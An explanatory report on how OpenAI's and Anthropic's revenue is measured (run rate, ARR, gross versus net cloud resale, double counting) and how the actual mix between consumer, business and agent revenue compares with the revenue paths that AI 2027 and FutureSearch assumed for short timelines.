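# Coding agents, enterprise APIs and consumer subscriptions: what AI companies' revenue mix says about short timelines

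## How AI companies charge and how their revenue is counted

Short timelines are the view that AI able to do most economically valuable work, including AI research, will arrive within a few years. Forecasters use AI companies' revenue as evidence about this view because businesses tend to pay for work that gets done, and because scenarios such as AI 2027 assumed that most of the revenue would soon come from agents. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, instead of answering one message at a time.

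Most of the available figures concern two developers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's figures are easier for outsiders to check because on October 26, 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI submitted its own paperwork confidentially in June and then postponed its listing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), so the public learns its figures from executives' statements and press reports on investor documents.

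### Three ways to sort the same dollar

One way to sort AI companies' revenue is by how they charge. Subscriptions have a fixed fee. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and Claude Max at $100 to $200. Consumption revenue varies with use and comes mainly through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to call a model. Companies usually charge for this use by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word.

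The difference between subscription and per-token pricing matters more for agents than for chat. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a 500-token chat answer costs a quarter of a cent. An agent that reads through a large program, edits it and reruns the tests until they pass might use 4 million tokens, which would cost $20, as much as a month of Claude Pro. A subscriber who gives the model ten times as much work pays the same fee until hitting a usage limit or moving to a more expensive plan, while an API customer pays ten times as much. Consumption revenue therefore tracks the amount of work fairly closely, though it also changes with the price per token, and some of the tokens are used on work that nobody needed.

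Revenue can also be sorted by who pays (a consumer or a business) or by what the model does (chat, coding or other work). These categories overlap. For example, when a programmer spends an afternoon fixing a bug with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the money can reach Anthropic by at least four routes.

| Route | How the charge works | Who pays | Where the money appears |
|---|---|---|---|
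| The programmer's own Pro or Max plan | Fixed monthly fee | The programmer | Consumer subscriptions |
| A seat on the employer's plan | Fixed fee per employee | The employer | Business subscriptions |
| The employer's API account | Per token | The employer | API revenue |
| The employer's account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Per token, on the cloud company's invoice | The employer | Cloud resale |

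Google, Amazon and Microsoft resell Claude to their cloud customers. Many firms already buy computing from one of these three companies and can add Claude to the same account. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

Revenue from consumer subscriptions includes some coding, and revenue from the API includes some chat, such as a shop's customer-service bot. The two totals therefore don't show how much revenue comes from chat and how much from coding.

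Revenue sorted by how customers pay is easy to confuse with revenue sorted by type of customer. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue, or roughly 83 percent, came from customers who paid by use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the enterprise share at roughly 80 percent. The two shares are close, but an employer's fixed-fee seats count only toward the enterprise share, and a hobbyist's API bill counts only toward the pay-by-use share. Calculating the share of revenue from coding would require further information about what customers did with the model.

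### Booked revenue, run rate and ARR

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a stated period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $240 in December for a year's subscription starting that month, the company books $20 for December and the remaining $220 over the next eleven months.

Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. AI companies and their investors quote it more than any other number, but there is no standard way to calculate it. Hürriyet Daily News notes that the usual method multiplies one month's sales by twelve, and that critics call the result imprecise or even misleading.

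Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of consumption fees by 13, multiplying current monthly subscription fees by 12, and adding the two, according to the S-1 definition reproduced in OnlyCFO (2026), a newsletter for finance executives. Thirteen 28-day periods cover 364 days. Anthropic presumably prefers them to calendar months because each contains the same number of weekends, when offices close and consumption revenue dips. The run rate is an operating estimate based on customers' usage and active subscriptions, so it will not match the accounts exactly.

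Suppose a company took $100 million in consumption fees over the last 28 days and now collects $25 million a month in subscriptions. Its run rate is $100 million × 13 plus $25 million × 12, or $1.6 billion. Over the past year, its consumption fees grew by 20 percent every 28 days and its subscription fees by 5 percent a month. The company's actual revenue for the year is the sum of what it collected in each period, which is less than the run rate because the earlier periods were smaller.

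| Invented company, $ million | Revenue over the past year | Run rate today |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 544 | 1,300 |
| Subscriptions | 233 | 300 |
| Total | 777 | 1,600 |
| Consumption share | 70% | 81% |

The run rate is a little over twice the past year's revenue, and growth accounts for nearly all of the difference. A company with flat sales has a run rate equal to its past year's revenue. If sales grow 5 percent a month, the run rate is about 1.3 times the past year's revenue. At 10 percent it is about 1.6 times, and at 20 percent about 2.3 times.

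Anthropic's own numbers show a gap of the same size. Its run rate was $71 billion at the end of September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), against roughly $35 billion booked over the preceding twelve months. (The second figure is a sum: 2025 revenue and nine-month 2026 revenue from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), less the first nine months of 2025 from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026).)

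As the last row of the table shows, consumption made up 70 percent of the invented company's revenue over the year but 81 percent of its run rate, because run rate gives extra weight to whatever is growing fastest. If coding agents are the fastest-growing product, their share of run rate will be higher than their share of booked revenue at the same date, even if both figures are accurate. Dividing a product's run rate by the whole company's booked revenue distorts the share more, and can make it twice the true one.

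There is still a reasonable case for using run rate. When a company grows severalfold in a year, the past year's revenue mostly reflects a much smaller business, and someone checking a dated forecast wants to know what customers are paying around that date. The weakness of run rate is that customers may not be obliged to keep paying, and one on a consumption plan can halve its use the next month. The Morningstar analyst called Anthropic's revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual.

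A single unusual month can also distort run-rate revenue. In May 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) relayed an anonymous claim, reported by Axios, that one company had spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. The claim is thinly sourced and may be exaggerated. But if those charges were consumption fees and fell within one 28-day window, Anthropic's formula would convert them into $6.5 billion of run rate.

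ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is a term from the software-subscription business. The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* defines it as the annualized value of recurring revenue from active subscriptions and contracts, typically without one-time payments. Read strictly, that definition would exclude most pay-per-token revenue. In practice, the industry uses ARR and run rate almost interchangeably. The $1 billion in the headline, for example, is how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a month's growth in the company's API business, whose customers generally pay by use. A press figure labeled ARR may well include usage-based revenue that isn't backed by a contract.

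### Double counting

Some companies sell coding tools that run on another company's model. Suppose a programmer pays a tool company $100 a month, and the tool company pays $60 of that to the model developer for the tokens the programmer used. The tool company correctly reports $100 of revenue, and the developer correctly reports $60. Adding the two figures to estimate the market for AI coding gives $160, although the programmer spent only $100.

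The best-known real case is Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere. Cursor depended on Anthropic's models and was among Anthropic's biggest customers in mid-2025, according to The Information's reporting, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. The same money can also fall into different categories in different companies' accounts. In the example, the tool company records the programmer's $100 as a subscription, and the developer records the $60 it receives as API consumption.

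Double counting can distort revenue growth as well as total revenue. Suppose the programmer cancels the tool and pays $100 a month for the developer's own coding agent. The developer's coding revenue rises from $60 to $100, a gain of two thirds, while the total across both companies falls from $160 to $100. The programmer still spends the same amount, and AI may be doing the same amount of coding for him.

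To avoid counting the same money twice, analysts can count only what final users pay or, equivalently, subtract each tool company's model purchases from its revenue. This requires knowing what the tool companies pay for models, which private companies rarely publish, so estimates of total coding revenue tend to include an overlap of unknown size. The problem does not arise within one company's accounts, because the developer did earn its $60 and that sum belongs in its own revenue mix.

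### Gross and net reporting of cloud resale

When a cloud provider resells a developer's model, the developer's reported revenue depends on whether it counts the customer's full payment or only what is left after the cloud provider's fee. Reuters calculated that cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales made through them in 2025. If a business pays $100 for Claude through its cloud account, about $84 therefore stays with Anthropic. Under gross reporting, Anthropic books $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. Under net reporting, it would book $84 of revenue and no expense for the fee, so its profit would be the same.

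Anthropic reports revenue gross, before subtracting partners' shares, while OpenAI reports only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends on who is the "principal" in the sale and who is the "agent", or go-between. The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. McKenna added that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and what they argue to the regulator.

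The underlying deals also differ, so the gap between the two developers is much wider than a $16 fee. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that when cloud providers resell Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and also pays the provider its share. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the computing when it sold OpenAI's models, and OpenAI counted only 20 percent of the sales as revenue. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of revenue from models that Microsoft hosts.

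These arrangements can make identical demand look like different businesses. For example, a developer's models might bring in $100 from subscriptions and $100 from sales through a cloud company.

| Treatment of the cloud sales | Subscriptions | Cloud resale | Total revenue | Resale share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | $100 | $100 | $200 | 50% |
| Net of a 16% fee | $100 | $84 | $184 | 46% |
| 20% share of sales | $100 | $20 | $120 | 17% |
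| No share of sales | $100 | $0 | $100 | 0% |

Customers buy the same things in every row, but the developer appears to get half its revenue from businesses in one row and all of it from subscriptions in another. Because cloud customers are mostly businesses that pay by use, comparing OpenAI's reported mix with Anthropic's will exaggerate how much OpenAI's models depend on consumers for revenue.

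It is unclear how much Anthropic's total revenue would shrink under net reporting. A source familiar with the company's finances told Axios 6 to 10 percent. That fits 2025, when the fees came to roughly $351 million by Reuters' calculation, or just under 8 percent of revenue. In the first half of 2026, however, fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times. That increase alone is about 17 percent of the $16.29 billion in revenue that Mint gives for the half-year. Unless a large part of those fees went to partners other than the cloud companies, Axios's range is too low for 2026.

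One estimate of OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion too high. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the error to investors who applied Anthropic's way of counting revenue to OpenAI.

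## The revenue mix that short-timeline scenarios assumed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes humans at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is ahead. When they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI this capable, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

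In *AI 2027*, AI companies in mid-2025 advertise personal assistants that can order dinner or add up a spreadsheet, but few people use them much. Specialised coding and research agents do better, and the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month. OpenBrain releases Agent-1, a more capable and reliable model, in early 2026, and Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper, late that year. It keeps its next models, Agent-2 and Agent-3, inside the company, where they speed up its AI research. Customers get nothing comparable until July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), by co-author Scott Alexander, likewise has agents improving gradually through 2025 and 2026, and coding agents becoming good enough to have a substantial effect in 2027.

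The scenario puts OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at $35 billion. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by another of the scenario's authors, gives $14 billion for 2025, $45 billion for 2026 and $140 billion for 2027. Dean started from OpenAI's revenue, which was $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. He expected growth to slow only gradually because agents would attract "high paying subscribers" for products such as "drop in remote workers", AIs that a firm could put to work on computer-based jobs much as it would new remote employees. For the split by product, he referred readers to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario.

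### FutureSearch's path to $100 billion

FutureSearch used OpenAI as its example in *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) and worked out how OpenAI could reach a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027.

FutureSearch started from total revenue, and its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, explained the reasoning in a Gradient Flow interview, *OpenAI's $125B Claim*. Microsoft took 28 years to reach $100 billion in revenue, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 6. If the time keeps shrinking by about 40 percent a decade, a leading AI company could get there in four years. For OpenAI, which passed $1 billion in 2023, that would be 2027. All five companies reached $100 billion, so the trend shows how fast the winners grew but is weak evidence of whether a particular company will be one of them. Schwarz thought growth this fast would require monopolistic dominance,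 which he called far from guaranteed.

FutureSearch then considered four possible sources of the revenue: consumer subscriptions, business software that assists employees, agents that do employees' work, and the API. It ended up with three revenue lines.

| OpenAI run rate, $ billion | Early 2025 | June 2027 | Growth | Share, early 2025 | Share, June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 3.8 | 14.5 | 3.8x | 58% | 15% |
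| Enterprise | 2.3 | 17.4 | 7.6x | 35% | 18% |
| Agents | 0.5 | 62.6 | 125x | 8% | 66% |
| Total | 6.6 | 94.5 | 14.3x | | |

Consumer and enterprise revenue both grow quickly in this scenario, but together they reach only $31.9 billion, about a third of the target, so agents have to supply the rest. FutureSearch said openly that it saw a huge new business in agents as the only way OpenAI could reach $100 billion by mid-2027. The two-thirds share for agents follows from assuming that total, so someone who doubts the total has no reason to expect the share.

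The text gives the June 2027 total as $99 billion, but the table's rows add up to $94.5 billion. The starting figures differ similarly, at about $7 billion in the text and $6.6 billion in the table. The text may include API revenue, which has no row. This is a guess, though OpenAI's API business was roughly the right size in 2024. Agents account for 63 percent of the $99 billion total.

The path also fits the scenario's calendar awkwardly. Agent revenue reaches $62.6 billion in June 2027, a month before OpenBrain releases its cheap remote worker, so nearly all of that revenue would have to come from Agent-1 and its variants. A company whose run rate passes $99 billion in June while tripling every year would book about $105 billion for the calendar year, well short of Dean's $140 billion. The June run rate and Dean's total could both be right if sales surge after July.

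### Five kinds of agent

FutureSearch divided agent revenue among five kinds of work:

- Assistants schedule meetings and handle correspondence.
- Customer service representatives answer enquiries and solve customers' problems.
- Knowledge workers gather data and write reports, as analysts and consultants do.
- Software engineers write, debug and maintain programs.
- R&D researchers carry out research, including research on AI itself.

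In FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), a general forecast from May 2025, the first kind, assistants, still need a person to oversee them, while the other four are in effect replacement workers at much higher prices. Reported monthly prices at the time were $2,000 for a simple agent, $10,000 for a software developer and $20,000 for a researcher of "PhD-level" ability. ChatGPT Pro, which included OpenAI's early research and web-browsing agents, cost $200 a month.

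The number of customers the path needs depends heavily on the price. At $200 a month, $62.6 billion a year takes 26 million subscriptions, more than the total number of paid ChatGPT subscriptions in April 2025. At $10,000 a month, it takes about 520,000, and each would have to be worth $120,000 a year to an employer.

FutureSearch's *Appendix* (2025) estimates what American employers pay the people in three of these occupations.

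| Occupation in the US | Workers | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 2.95 million | $118 billion |
| Software engineering | 1.66 million | $229 billion |
| R&D | 1.51 million | $173 billion |

The three salary bills add up to $520 billion, and $62.6 billion is 12 percent of that. That share doesn't sound absurd for a product that can do the work, especially since OpenAI sells worldwide and the total leaves out assistants and most knowledge workers. But an AI company may collect only a small part of the salaries its product replaces. An agent that does a $100,000 job for $5,000 brings in a twentieth of the salary.

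The salary bills also give a rough idea of how much agent revenue would come from coding. If agents took the same fraction of each of the three bills, software engineering would provide 44 percent of that revenue, and less once assistants and other office workers were included. Agents may well take a larger fraction of the software engineering bill, because running a program is a quick way to check the work. Even so, a company that got two thirds of its revenue from agents, nearly all of it for coding, would match the agent share in FutureSearch's sketch without having reached it by selling several kinds of labor, as FutureSearch described.

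### Why FutureSearch ruled out the API

FutureSearch estimated that in June 2024 OpenAI's API had a run rate of about $510 million, 15 percent of the company's total. The API was growing, but prices per token were falling fast and customers could easily switch to another developer. Schwarz told Gradient Flow that the market was a race to the bottom on price and that his own company had moved its spending away from OpenAI. He thought it very implausible that API revenue would grow to $10 billion.

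Schwarz was nearly as doubtful about chat. Google, Meta and others offered good chatbots for free, and he couldn't see tens of millions of people paying $20 a month for long. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* calculates that earning $50 billion a year from ChatGPT, as OpenAI projected for 2028, would take the equivalent of 210 million Plus subscriptions. OpenAI had 20 million paid subscriptions of all kinds in April 2025. That left agents, which Schwarz called the only credible path to revenue on that scale, though still an uncertain one.

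The case against the API also applies to agents. A firm that can switch models "on a dime" can probably switch coding agents within a few weeks. FutureSearch expected agents to have more pricing power because customers would compare the price with a salary. That holds while one developer's agent is clearly the best, but Schwarz saw no lasting technical leader in 2025. Once two or three agents are about equally good, customers will compare them with each other, and the price should fall toward the cost of running the model.

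FutureSearch's categories overlap too. It named Operator, Deep Research and Codex, OpenAI's agents for web browsing, research and coding, as sources of agent revenue. A Codex subscription therefore belongs in the agents row, but the same work bought by the token may count as API revenue. Strong API sales could mean that FutureSearch was wrong about the API, or that it was right about agents and customers paid for them by the token.

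### What forecasters and OpenAI expected

FutureSearch considered its own path unlikely. A month after publishing it, the company gave a median forecast of $39 billion for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027, with an 80 percent interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. The path's total was above $70 billion, the forecast's 90th percentile, so its implied probability was less than 10 percent.

The May 2025 forecast also had a different revenue mix. At the median, agents brought in $3.7 billion, enterprise products $9 billion and the API $5 billion, which leaves roughly $21 billion for consumer subscriptions if the parts add up to the total. Most of the agent money came from 1.1 million people paying $200 a month for assistants like Deep Research. The forecast included no AI software engineers or researchers. The same forecasters had published agent figures of $62.6 billion and $3.7 billion for the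 same month because the first was what reaching $100 billion would require and the second was what they expected to happen. Even in the high case of $60 billion to $90 billion that he discussed in the interview, Schwarz expected agents to bring in at least a third of the revenue, a much weaker claim than two thirds.

OpenAI's own plan fell in between. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* reports figures that The Information took from internal OpenAI documents in early 2025.

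| OpenAI's projection, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscriptions | 8 | 14 | 24 | 50 |
| API | 2 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| Agents | 3 | 6 | 10 | 28 |
| New products, including income from free users | – | 4 | 8 | 25 |
| Total | 13 | 29 | 54 | 125 |
| Agents' share | 23% | 21% | 19% | 22% |

Agent revenue grows about ninefold in this plan, but its share of the total stays close to a fifth because everything else grows nearly as fast. ChatGPT remains the largest product throughout. OpenAI expected the API to bring in more than agents in 2027, the reverse of FutureSearch's judgment. According to the same report, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that backs OpenAI, planned to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's agent products, which makes the 2025 agent figure look less like evidence of broad demand.

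OpenAI's figures are revenue for a calendar year, and FutureSearch's are a run rate in June. For a steadily growing company the two are close, because lower revenue before June roughly offsets higher revenue after it. The different measures therefore don't explain the gap between $10 billion and $62.6 billion.

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026) has since more than doubled its median forecast for OpenAI's total run rate in mid-2027, from $42 billion in June 2026 to $95 billion by November 14, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of $64 billion to $145 billion. OpenAI's internal target was $62 billion. The new median is almost equal to the sum of the rows in the 2025 path. That total once seemed to require an extraordinary agent business. Now that it is the central estimate, reaching it will be weaker evidence about short timelines than it would have seemed in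 2025, and the revenue mix has become more informative than the total.

### A yardstick for autumn 2026

June 2027 is still some way off, so the figures below for the revenue mix before then are interpolated from the two ends of FutureSearch's path. FutureSearch did not forecast these figures itself.

The calculation assumes that each revenue line grows by a constant percentage every month for the 27 months from March 2025 to June 2027. September 2026 is 18 months in, or two thirds of the way, so each line's value at that point is its starting value multiplied by its total growth factor raised to the power of two thirds. For agents, this is 0.5 × 125.2^(2/3), or $12.5 billion.

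| Interpolated run rate, $ billion | Mar 2025 | Mar 2026 | Sep 2026 | Dec 2026 | Jun 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
| Enterprise | 2.3 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 17.4 |
| Agents | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 62.6 |
| Total | 6.6 | 16.8 | 30.7 | 43.3 | 94.5 |
| Agents' share | 8% | 25% | 41% | 49% | 66% |

Agents should therefore make up about 41 percent of the leading company's revenue run rate in autumn 2026, after becoming its largest source of revenue over the summer. To stay on this path, agent revenue has to grow nearly 20 percent a month, doubling about every four months, while consumer revenue grows 5 percent a month and enterprise revenue 8 percent.

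The same method, applied to FutureSearch's median forecast, gives agents about 8 percent of revenue in September 2026. The calculation starts from $0.5 billion of agent revenue in a total of $8 billion and ends at $3.7 billion of $39 billion. OpenAI's plan had agents at 21 percent for all of 2026. The three figures differ enough that even rough data on the real mix could show which is closest.

The starting date has little effect on the agents' projected share for September 2026. FutureSearch dated its opening figures only to "early 2025", and starting in January instead of March raises the share from 41 to 43 percent. The assumption of steady growth matters more. In the scenario, agents become much more useful in 2027, so their sales might grow slowly at first and then very fast. Their share in autumn 2026 would then be below 41 percent even if the scenario's path later proved right. A share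 of 30 percent would therefore be only mild evidence against that path, but at 10 percent, agents would need to grow at a rate that few businesses of any size have sustained.

The 41 percent also applies only to run rate. Along the same path, agents' share of revenue booked over the twelve months to September 2026 is about 29 percent, which is the figure to compare with a company's annual accounts.

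Dollars and shares can give different answers too. FutureSearch's November page cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's run rate was near $50 billion at the end of September 2026, far above the $31 billion on the interpolated path. If $12.5 billion of that came from agents, OpenAI would have met the yardstick in dollars and missed it in share, at 25 percent. The share is the better test of whether agents had become the main business. The dollar figure is the better test of whether customers were buying as much agent work as the path assumed. (The path's total is also somewhat low by the scenario's own standards, since Dean expected a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026 and the interpolation gives $43 billion.)

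### Does the breakdown matter?

*Comments on "AI 2027"*, an online critique of the scenario, disputes both the size and the mix of the revenue forecast. It points out that the $140 billion forecast for 2027 was more than OpenAI itself hoped to earn in 2029. FutureSearch had also estimated 27 million paying ChatGPT subscribers for April 2025, about a third more than the actual 20 million. Consumer subscriptions matter little to the forecast's growth, but they were the only part of it that anyone could check at the time.

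The critic's main objection to the mix was that FutureSearch seemed to assume OpenAI would have a near-monopoly in agents, similar to its position in consumer chat. Consumers had flocked to ChatGPT, but businesses buy differently, and OpenAI had no large technical lead to attract them. If the leading company had 40 percent of the agent market instead of nearly all of it, customers would have to spend over $150 billion a year on agents for that company to earn $62.6 billion.

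One of the scenario's authors replied that the exact breakdown mattered little. His broader argument was that, with agents as good as those in the story, a plausible monthly price multiplied by a plausible number of subscribers could reach about $100 billion. He also said this didn't require a monopoly, because OpenBrain has a clear lead over its rivals and could turn it into a large market share. OpenBrain was meant to represent whichever company came out ahead, not OpenAI in particular.

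The critic was not persuaded, because OpenBrain's lead is three to nine months and large corporate software contracts often take longer than that to close. The people who sign them may also never use the product, and may prefer a familiar supplier to the best one.

Revenue growth since then has made the scenario look more accurate on this point. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, reached its $71 billion run rate while OpenAI also grew quickly, and neither had a monopoly. Slow corporate purchasing evidently did not prevent very fast growth, perhaps because a customer that pays by use can start with one team and a small bill instead of first negotiating a large contract. This growth supports the general forecast of rapid business revenue, but it doesn't establish that the customers were buying replacement workers.

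This reply makes the scenario a much less specific prediction. If the breakdown matters little, neither the split among five kinds of agent nor the success of one company over another can count against the scenario. This is partly reasonable, since nobody could have known in April 2025 whether customer service or accounting would adopt agents first. But a forecast of $100 billion from any combination of products would not be about agents, because a company could reach that figure mostly from chat subscriptions and advertising.

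The argument about price and subscribers still depends on the quality of the agents, and that part can be tested. Customers should be paying far more for an agent than for a chatbot, whether by subscription or by the token, because the agent does work they would otherwise pay a person to do. The revenue should also come from work in several occupations, since the remote worker in the scenario can do more than write software. And if FutureSearch was right that agents were the only way to reach $100 billion by mid-2027, a company that does so should be earning most of its revenue from them.

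## Consumer subscriptions and the changing mix at OpenAI

In mid-2024 individual ChatGPT subscribers probably supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue. By autumn 2026 businesses were paying the company more than consumers were.

### FutureSearch's estimate for June 2024

FutureSearch estimated OpenAI's run rate by product as of June 12, 2024. ChatGPT Plus is the $20-a-month plan for individuals, Team was the plan for small groups, and Enterprise is for large organisations. The last column shows each product's revenue per customer.

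| Product | Customers | Run rate | Share | Revenue per customer per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 7.7 million | $1.9 billion | 56% | $21 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 1.2 million seats | $714 million | 21% | $50 |
| API | – | $510 million | 15% | – |
| ChatGPT Team | 980,000 seats | $290 million | 8% | $25 |

FutureSearch gathered the public information on OpenAI's finances, discarded what looked unreliable and chose the calculation that required the least inference. It based its Plus figure on data from electronic receipts. For Enterprise, it combined the number of seats OpenAI had announced with a price quoted to someone who had inquired. The Team figure is more speculative because it relies on the ratio of large-company seats to small-team seats at comparable apps. FutureSearch gave no margins of error.

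A commenter objected to FutureSearch's estimate of API revenue for June 2024, pointing out that The Information had reported an API run rate about twice as high, $1 billion, in March. FutureSearch replied that Plus, Enterprise and various smaller products already came to about $2.2 billion at the start of April. Adding $1 billion would make $3.2 billion, so OpenAI would have grown by only $200 million before its $3.4 billion total became public in mid-June, after growing by an estimated $1.2 billion in the first quarter. The higher API figure therefore looks odd, but it is still possible, since growth can be uneven and the first-quarter figure was an estimate. At $1 billion, the API would have been 29 percent of revenue instead of 15 percent.

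FutureSearch estimated that business customers (Enterprise, Team and the API) supplied 44 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024. *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026) reports that Brockman recalled a business share of around 30 percent, which The American Bazaar dates to 2025. FutureSearch may have overestimated business revenue. But consumer subscriptions also grew very quickly between the two years, so the business share could have fallen while business revenue rose.

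By the start of 2026 the business share of revenue was rising again. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, later said that revenue was 60 percent consumer and 40 percent business at the start of the year. In March OpenAI put the business share at "more than 40%" and expected consumer and business revenue to be equal by the end of the year. Dresser, its revenue chief, repeated both points in *The next phase of enterprise AI*. Total annualised revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and just over $25 billion two months later, according to figures from The Information in RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. Business customers were therefore paying about $8.6 billion a year at the start of 2026 and more than $10 billion a year by March.

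### When business overtook consumer

Friar told shareholders on August 14, 2026 that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to a person at the meeting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Brockman said the same publicly at a Wall Street Journal conference on November 4. He said the change happened in the third quarter and credited OpenAI's coding agents, according to the Journal's account, carried in Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Together, the two statements imply that business revenue overtook consumer revenue between the start of July and mid-August.

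Both executives were speaking while OpenAI was raising money and preparing to go public, and neither account gives an exact new split. Some outside evidence also suggests that OpenAI's business sales grew quickly. Mint cites a September analysis by OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, covering about 120,000 companies that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. Anthropic received three quarters of these companies' spending on the two developers at the beginning of the year, but by September the split was roughly even. The analysis doesn't confirm that OpenAI's business sales exceeded its consumer sales, because it compares only business spending on the two developers.

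When OpenAI announced its millionth business customer in November 2025, it counted every organisation paying for ChatGPT for Work (its business plans at the time) or for models through its developer platform. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Marks 1 Million Business Customer Milestone* quotes this definition, which applies to customers rather than revenue, but OpenAI presumably divides its revenue in much the same way. If so, an office worker's seat for drafting emails would count as business revenue, and a freelance programmer's Plus subscription would count as consumer revenue.

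### The $70 billion that was $50 billion

Calculating the new split in dollars requires a reliable total, and the press reported the wrong one for nine days. On September 29, Hu and Singh reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, that the run rate was approaching $70 billion, up more than 70 percent since the start of July. Axios had published the story first.

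On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was almost $50 billion at the end of September, based on financial documents OpenAI had shared with investors, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*. Axios corrected its own story the same day. Its sources said the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue for comparison with Anthropic, which counts customers' full payments to cloud partners (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Friar confirmed the lower figure on the record in November, telling the journalist Deirdre Bosa that OpenAI had ended the third quarter close to $50 billion. The Wall Street Journal mentions the interview in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), carried by Hindustan Times.

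Investors may also have counted July's growth twice. They added 70 percent to an earlier estimate of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* The $40 billion was already a grossed-up figure, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times. But Sacra (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, dates the $40 billion to July, when revenue grew by about 20 percent, and the 70 percent covers growth from the start of that month. Removing July's growth from the $40 billion gives $33 billion, and adding 70 percent to that gives about $57 billion. If investors reached their figure this way, roughly $11 billion of the excess came from counting July twice and only about $7 billion from cloud partners' sales.

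The lower run rate fits OpenAI's booked revenue. A company whose run rate grows steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion over three months, a rise of 70 percent, should book about $9.7 billion. OpenAI booked $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that investors who tried to restate OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. The shares below therefore use the $50 billion run rate.

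### How fast each side grew

Growth rates can narrow down the new split. Brockman said OpenAI's run rate grew 70 percent in the third quarter and the business part doubled, so the business share in September was about 1.18 times (2 ÷ 1.7) the share in June.

Business revenue was still below consumer revenue in June, so its share was under 50 percent. Sacra reports that by mid-August total revenue had risen 35 percent since the start of the quarter and business revenue 50 percent, which means the business share had grown by a factor of 1.11. The business share was above half by then, so it must have started above 45 percent. Multiplying 45 and 50 percent by 1.18 gives a business share of 53 to 59 percent at the end of September.

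| OpenAI run rate, $ billion | Consumer | Business | Total | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, FutureSearch's estimate | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 44% |
| End of 2025 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 21.4 | 40% |
| End of September 2026 | 21–24 | 26–29 | 50 | 53–59% |
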